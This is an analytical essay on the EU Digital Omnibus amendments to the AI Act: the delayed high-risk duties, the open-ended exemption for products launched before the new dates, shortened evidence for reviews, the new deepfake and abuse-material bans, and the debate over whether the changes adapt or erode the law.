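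Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of identifiable people without their consent. The ban closes the gap that the first review identified. It covers systems built to make such material, and general image generators if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. Those precautions might include filters, training a model to refuse, or acting on reports of misuse. A person or firm using a system breaks the ban only by using it with the intention of making such material.

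The AI Office becomes the sole supervisor of many AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group develops both, and of AI in very large online platforms and search engines. Parliament and the Council excluded several kinds of system from the first category, including those for critical infrastructure and the courts. The Commission had wanted to define the Office's powers in a later act of its own, but the legislators wrote them into the law. The Office can inspect premises, demand access to systems, and impose fines and daily penalties.

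This adds more powers than duties, and it takes cases away from national authorities. Whether supervision becomes stricter will depend on staffing. The Commission estimated that the new tasks would need the equivalent of 53 full-time staff, 15 of whom it could redeploy. The law provides for "adequate resources" but leaves the amount to the EU's budget procedure.

### How a temporary delay can exempt a product indefinitely

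Article 111(2) exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the high-risk duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Under recital 39, this exemption applies to a whole "type and model", so a provider that has lawfully sold one unit may go on selling others of the same design.

A firm that first sells a hiring tool on 15 November 2027, 17 days before the Annex III duties begin, may still be selling it to new employers in 2032 without having met the high-risk requirements. A competitor that launches an equivalent tool on 15 December 2027 must meet them all from the start. Under the original cut-off of 2 August 2026, both firms would have had to comply from their first sale. The postponement lasts 16 months, but the exemption for products launched in that period has no end date. The same applies to Annex I systems launched before August 2028.

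The Act exempted older systems from the beginning, and the Commission's proposal kept that exemption. The Omnibus moved the cut-off date and spelled out that later copies of those systems are also exempt.

The exemption's effect depends on what counts as a significant change, which Article 111 does not define. Hiring software changes often. A new way of ranking candidates would probably end the exemption, but it is less clear whether retraining the existing model on recent data would. The rule rewards firms that launch before the deadline and then avoid major changes, even ones that would make the product safer. The Act's prohibitions still apply to exempt systems, as do other laws, such as those on data protection and discrimination.

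Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design has changed. A hiring tool whose design has not changed must therefore comply by then if it was designed for city governments, but not if it was designed for private employers, so a job applicant's protection may depend on who is hiring.

### Less experience for the reviews to draw on

Because the review dates in Article 112 stayed the same, the Commission will have less experience of the high-risk duties when it reports. The table shows how long the duties will have applied on each review date, with the original figure in brackets:

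| Review due | Annex III duties | Annex I duties |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2028: high-risk areas, transparency and supervision | 8 months (24) | 0 months (12) |
| 2 August 2029: the Act as a whole | 20 months (36) | 12 months (24) |
| 2 August 2031: enforcement | 44 months (60) | 36 months (48) |

Even these figures overstate the available evidence, because the Commission has to stop collecting data before it reports. In the first review, the consultation closed ten months before publication. With the same gap, the evidence for the August 2028 reports would end in October 2027, two months before the Annex III duties begin. The evidence for the 2029 evaluation would cover about ten months of those duties and two months of the duties for Annex I systems.

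The exemption for older systems further reduces the evidence. Many of the hiring and credit tools in use in 2028 may still be exempt, so the Commission will have fewer compliant systems and enforcement cases to study. It could compare exempt systems with compliant ones, but the high-risk rules do not require exempt providers to keep the records this would need.

Other parts of the Act will be easier to judge by August 2028, when the original prohibitions will have applied for three and a half years and the rules on general-purpose models for three. That is a reason not to postpone all the reviews. Parliament and the Council could have kept the 2028 date for these provisions and added a later one for the high-risk duties.

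The Commission's proposal relied on the Act's regular evaluations to monitor the amendments as well. The 2029 evaluation will therefore have to cover both the high-risk duties and the changes to them, when those duties will have applied for at most 20 months. The general evaluation after that is not due until August 2033.

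## Adaptation or erosion: the arguments and the evidence

### The case for adaptation

The argument that the Omnibus adapts the Act starts from the fact that standards, guidance and national authorities were late. Providers could have complied without the standards, but the Act needs national authorities to enforce it. In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, Laura Caroli considers the member states' delays in setting up these authorities the more important factor. Those delays make the postponement easier to defend in practice, because duties that nobody can enforce protect people less.

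Supporters also argue that starting on time would have added little protection and raised costs, because a provider might have had to redo its work once a standard appeared. This is plausible for requirements that involve technical measurement, but less so for others. A provider can make its program keep logs, and an employer can assign someone to check its decisions, without waiting for a standard. The legislators could have started those duties on time and postponed the rest. The delay also had costs. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026), a think-tank critique of the proposal, notes that firms that prepared for August 2026 may already have spent money on compliance and may now have to spend more.

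The legislators kept the Act's aims and most of its core requirements. Recital 1 of the amending regulation restates the aims, and a new hiring tool will have to meet largely the same requirements in December 2027 as it would have in August 2026. The Commission stated in its proposal that the amendments would not change the Act's effect on fundamental rights because they affected neither its scope nor its substantive requirements. But the delay does change the effect, because the requirements protect people only once they apply. Parliament and the Council also changed the scope by narrowing the definition of a safety component and moving machinery to another law, so the Commission's reasoning does not apply to the law they adopted.

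The last argument is that elected institutions made the decision openly. They restored the registration duty that the Commission wanted to abolish and added two bans, including one on undressing apps, which they probably would not have done if they were simply following industry's wishes. However, they were negotiating against the August 2026 deadline, which made the bill hard to reject. The bans also do not make up for the delay, because they address a different harm and would not help, for example, a job applicant whom a faulty program rejects in 2027.

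### The link to the review clause

The legislators tied only the new bans to the review clause. Recital 40, which justifies the postponement, does not mention a review. The Commission kept the Omnibus separate from the evaluation of the AI Act from the start. Its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), SWD(2025) 836, presents the Omnibus as the first step in a simplification programme that follows the Commission president's political guidelines for 2024–2029. It lists the evaluation separately, for 2029.

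Of the changes that softened duties, the one to AI literacy comes closest to being based on experience. Firms had been required since February 2025 to ensure that their staff understood AI, whereas the other duties that the Omnibus softened had not yet started to apply. Recital 8 cites stakeholders' experience, and data indicating that the duty burdens smaller firms in particular. It cites nothing on whether staff had become better at using AI, so the legislators apparently had no evidence of what the duty achieved.

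### The case for erosion

Critics argue that industry asked for a pause and got one at the public's expense. Industry did ask, and the European AI Forum (2025), an industry body, published a position paper a month before the proposal. But others asked too. The Commission's staff working document lists calls for simplification from the EU's political institutions, and Verfassungsblog (2026) quotes Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister who wrote an influential report on European competitiveness.

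| When | Who | Request |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Draghi, in his report | Simpler and better aligned EU rules |
| March 2025 | EU heads of state and government | Further review of EU law to simplify it |
| July 2025 | Heads of European companies, in an open letter | A two-year pause |
| September 2025 | Draghi, in a speech | A pause until "we better understand the drawbacks" |
| September 2025 | European Parliament | Easier compliance without compromising core policy aims |
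| 14 October 2025 | European AI Forum | Simplification, with the Act's timeline among the problems |
| 23 October 2025 | EU heads of state and government | A digital simplification package, quickly |

According to the Jacques Delors Centre, the Trump administration also pressured the EU by threatening sanctions and retaliation over digital rules that affect American companies' revenue and dominance.

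The changes defer protection, but how much people lose depends on what would have happened without them. With few standards ready and some authorities not yet in place, the duties might have achieved little in the first months after August 2026. But the exemption for products launched before the new dates can last long after the standards and authorities are in place, so this argument does not justify it.

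The claim that industry's requests caused the changes is the weakest part of the case. The Jacques Delors Centre reports that Google and Meta lobbied heavily on the omnibus proposals. It cites a study by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks lobbying, which found that the proposals closely matched big technology companies' positions. The Centre also reports 38 meetings between Meta and members of three right-wing groups in Parliament, but not what they discussed. The Commission's proposal mentions "a large number of bilateral meetings" with stakeholders in 2025 but doesn't name the stakeholders. This evidence shows that companies had access and that the proposals suited them, but not that the meetings changed anyone's decision.

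The missing standards and the pressure from heads of government could have led to the same delay. These causes are not fully independent of industry, since companies lobby governments. But the legislators did not give industry everything it requested. The company heads wanted a two-year delay, but the legislators postponed the Annex III duties by 16 months. The industry association Connect Europe supported ending the registration of exempt systems, but the legislators kept the requirement.

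Minutes or successive drafts showing that officials changed a text after a meeting would be stronger evidence. The changes to machinery and safety components would be a good place to look for it, because late standards cannot explain a permanent change in scope. The official reasons for these changes are overlapping laws and an unclear definition. Both may be good reasons even if manufacturers asked for the changes.

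Businesses' dissatisfaction with the result does not rule out capture, since an industry can get much of what it wants and still ask for more. Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, describes Politico's interviews with 17 companies, consultancies and trade bodies, in which firms called the EU's simplification drive too slow, costly and complicated. However, the interviews covered many sectors besides AI.

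### The missing impact assessment

The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment for the Omnibus, although its "Better Regulation" rules provide for such assessments to compare policy options before it makes a proposal. In the proposal, it described the amendments as "technical in nature" and claimed that there were no policy options worth comparing. But there was at least one, because Parliament and the Council rejected the Commission's conditional start date and chose fixed dates instead. The Commission could also have compared a shorter delay, or a delay for only some duties.

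The Commission offered the staff working document, which covers the whole digital package, instead of an impact assessment. About fifteen of its pages concern the AI Act, and about two of those deal with preserving the Act's objectives and with other impacts.

The Commission estimated that the AI amendments would save €297.2 million to €433.2 million. According to the Jacques Delors Centre's partial breakdown of this estimate, ending firms' AI literacy duty would save €222.75 million a year, and ending the registration of exempt systems would save €148,500 a year, or €100 per company. If the total is also annual, the literacy duty accounts for at least half of it. But the estimate does not match the adopted law, which keeps a weaker literacy duty and a shorter form of registration. The larger estimate of €5 billion covers businesses' savings from the whole digital package by 2029.

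The Centre mainly objects that the Commission counted savings but not costs. Without registration, for example, authorities might have had to spend more to find systems that providers had wrongly declared exempt. The Commission answered that any costs of adapting would be limited because the amendments were targeted.

The Commission received 718 responses to three consultations in the spring of 2025, 513 to a call for evidence that autumn, and 106 from a panel of small and medium-sized firms. The spring consultations were mainly about AI adoption, cybersecurity and data policy, but included questions on simplification. Such responses can show which rules firms find burdensome, but they are a poor way to measure how a delay would harm people affected by high-risk systems. Not all respondents favoured changing the law. According to the staff working document, stakeholders repeatedly asked for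 clarity on how to apply the rules more than for new ones.

In June 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s compliance with its ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2026) found maladministration in how the Commission had prepared proposals on corporate sustainability, migrant smuggling and farm policy. The Commission had skipped impact assessments, citing urgency, which its rules do not define. In the sustainability case, it gave its departments less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment.

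The decision does not cover the AI Omnibus, for which the Commission cited the technical nature of the changes, not urgency. The Commission also prepared the AI Omnibus better, issuing the staff working document together with the proposal and holding a public call for evidence. But the AI Omnibus shares the more basic weakness that nobody compared the options. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission agreed to record and explain future exemptions from its rules, but the Ombudsman found its plans not concrete enough.

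A missing impact assessment does not automatically invalidate an EU law. But the Court of Justice requires legislators to have enough information to judge whether a measure is proportionate, as the Jacques Delors Centre explains. The Centre considers it uncertain whether the omnibus proposals meet this requirement and warns of legal challenges.

### Data protection authorities and civil society

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU institutions, issued a joint opinion on 20 January 2026. They were concerned that later dates could weaken the protection of fundamental rights, and recommended keeping the literacy and registration duties so that companies remained accountable. Civil society organisations also strongly opposed ending registration.

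The authorities also wanted strict limits on a change to the rules for sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin. The Act had let providers of high-risk systems use such data in exceptional cases to find and correct bias. The Omnibus extends this permission to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them. The adopted text allows such use only where "strictly necessary" and requires safeguards such as deleting the data afterwards. The authorities objected too that the planned EU-level sandbox gave data protection authorities no explicit role. Under Recital 25, the relevant supervisory authorities should now take part when a sandbox involves personal data.

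The legislators therefore met the authorities' concerns at least partly on everything except the dates, though not necessarily because of the opinion.

### More time for the same problems

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo takes a third view in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026). Raposo welcomes the ban on sexual deepfakes but argues that the Act overregulates, that its main problems lie in its design, and that the Omnibus mostly bought time. One design problem is that the same standards are meant to serve fields as different as healthcare, policing and education. Another is the shortage of bodies qualified to assess products under several EU laws at once. The Omnibus lets one body do a combined assessment, but this helps only if enough suitable bodies exist.

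Raposo also sees little reason for firms to join a regulatory sandbox. Participants who act in good faith and follow the agreed plan are protected from fines, but they remain liable for any harm they cause and get no tax relief or similar incentive. The new EU-level sandbox gives smaller firms priority access but leaves these terms unchanged.

The extra time has some value, since the first standard has now appeared and others are being prepared. Raposo's description of the changes as more cosmetic than real leaves out machinery and the new definition of a safety component, both of which permanently change the Act's scope. Because the high-risk duties have never applied, there is no direct evidence of how much innovation they would prevent.

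Raposo is more persuasive on complexity, arguing that uncertain rules favour companies with enough lawyers and money to deal with them. Some critics of deregulation share this concern. The Jacques Delors Centre argues that loopholes favour large foreign technology companies, and The Good Lobby (2026), a civil society organisation, suggests that the Omnibus may have made the rules more complicated.

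### Simplification without loss of protection

Philipp Hacker, Robert Kilian and Jana Costas conducted 15 interviews and held a workshop with companies, associations and civil society groups to find ways to simplify the Act without weakening it. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, published their study with support from the German AI Association. An earlier Bertelsmann Stiftung white paper on the same research concluded that the greatest obstacle was poor coordination between the AI Act and other EU laws, rather than the Act itself. Small firms in particular struggled with duties from several laws at once.

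The study recommends avoiding duplicate checks, making documentation depend more on risk, clarifying who is liable along the supply chain and consolidating supervision. Fifteen interviews cannot show how common each problem is, and the association has an interest in lighter rules. Still, removing duplicate work is different from removing protection, and parts of the Omnibus do the former:

- An organisation that must assess a system's effects on fundamental rights can reuse relevant parts of its data protection assessment.
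- A body that tests products can apply once for approval under both the AI Act and product-safety law, where the product law provides for this.
- If one company turns another's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must share technical documentation and known failure modes, unless it had clearly ruled out such use.

These changes make compliance easier without exempting any system from the high-risk requirements. A later start date, by contrast, means no one has to meet those requirements until the delay ends.

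### Applying the tests

The new bans meet the tests for adaptive regulation better than the rest of the Omnibus does:

| Test | Later dates | Lighter or moved duties | New bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned in advance | Failed | Failed | Partly met |
| Evidence on how the rule works | Failed | Mostly failed | Met |
| Change follows from the evidence | Partly met | Undecided | Met |
| Aims stay constant | Undecided | Undecided | Met |

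Article 113 contained no procedure for moving the dates, and nobody could study the effects of duties that had not begun. The late standards support some delay, but the Commission presented no comparison to show why it should last 16 months rather than six or 24. Among the lighter duties, only AI literacy partly meets the evidence test. The bans only partly meet the planning test because Parliament and the Council agreed on them before the Commission had completed its review.

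The legislators restated the Act's aims, but they accepted less protection, at least for a time, in return for lower costs. Without an estimate of the protection lost, no one can tell whether they kept or changed the balance between those aims.

The remaining test is whether rules can become stricter as well as lighter. The Omnibus as a whole passes, mainly because of the new bans.

On capture, the dates clearly shifted towards what industry requested. The law probably shifted away from the public interest for the products that stay exempt, but whether it did so for the rest is undecided, as is whether industry's own actions caused the shift. Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture also requires a consistent or repeated shift, which a single amending law cannot show.

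### The digital fitness check

The next opportunity for changes is the digital fitness check, a review of the combined effect of the EU's digital laws. As of March 2026, the Commission planned to adopt it in the first quarter of 2027, according to the Jacques Delors Centre. The staff working document calls it the "second step" after the Omnibus. The check is meant to test how the rules support competitiveness and identify where the Commission should propose further adjustments before its term ends.

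CCIA Europe (2026), a technology industry association, has already submitted 18 recommendations on AI and other digital rules. In its *Commission work programme 2027* (2026), published in November, the European Commission promises further simplification after 12 omnibus packages. The Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv welcomed this direction in *EU-kommissionen fortsätter förenklingsarbetet på det digitala området*. However, the work programme also lists AI agents that hack other systems among the threats Europe faces, so the next amendments could make some rules stricter.

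The fitness check will come before the high-risk duties apply, so it cannot draw on experience with them, but it could still lead to another postponement. The Omnibus took a little over eight months from proposal to entry into force. At the same pace, a bill proposed in mid-March 2027 would enter into force in late November, just before the Annex III duties begin on 2 December. If the main standards are ready by then, a second delay would be much harder to attribute to missing tools, and the argument that it reflected regulatory capture would be stronger.
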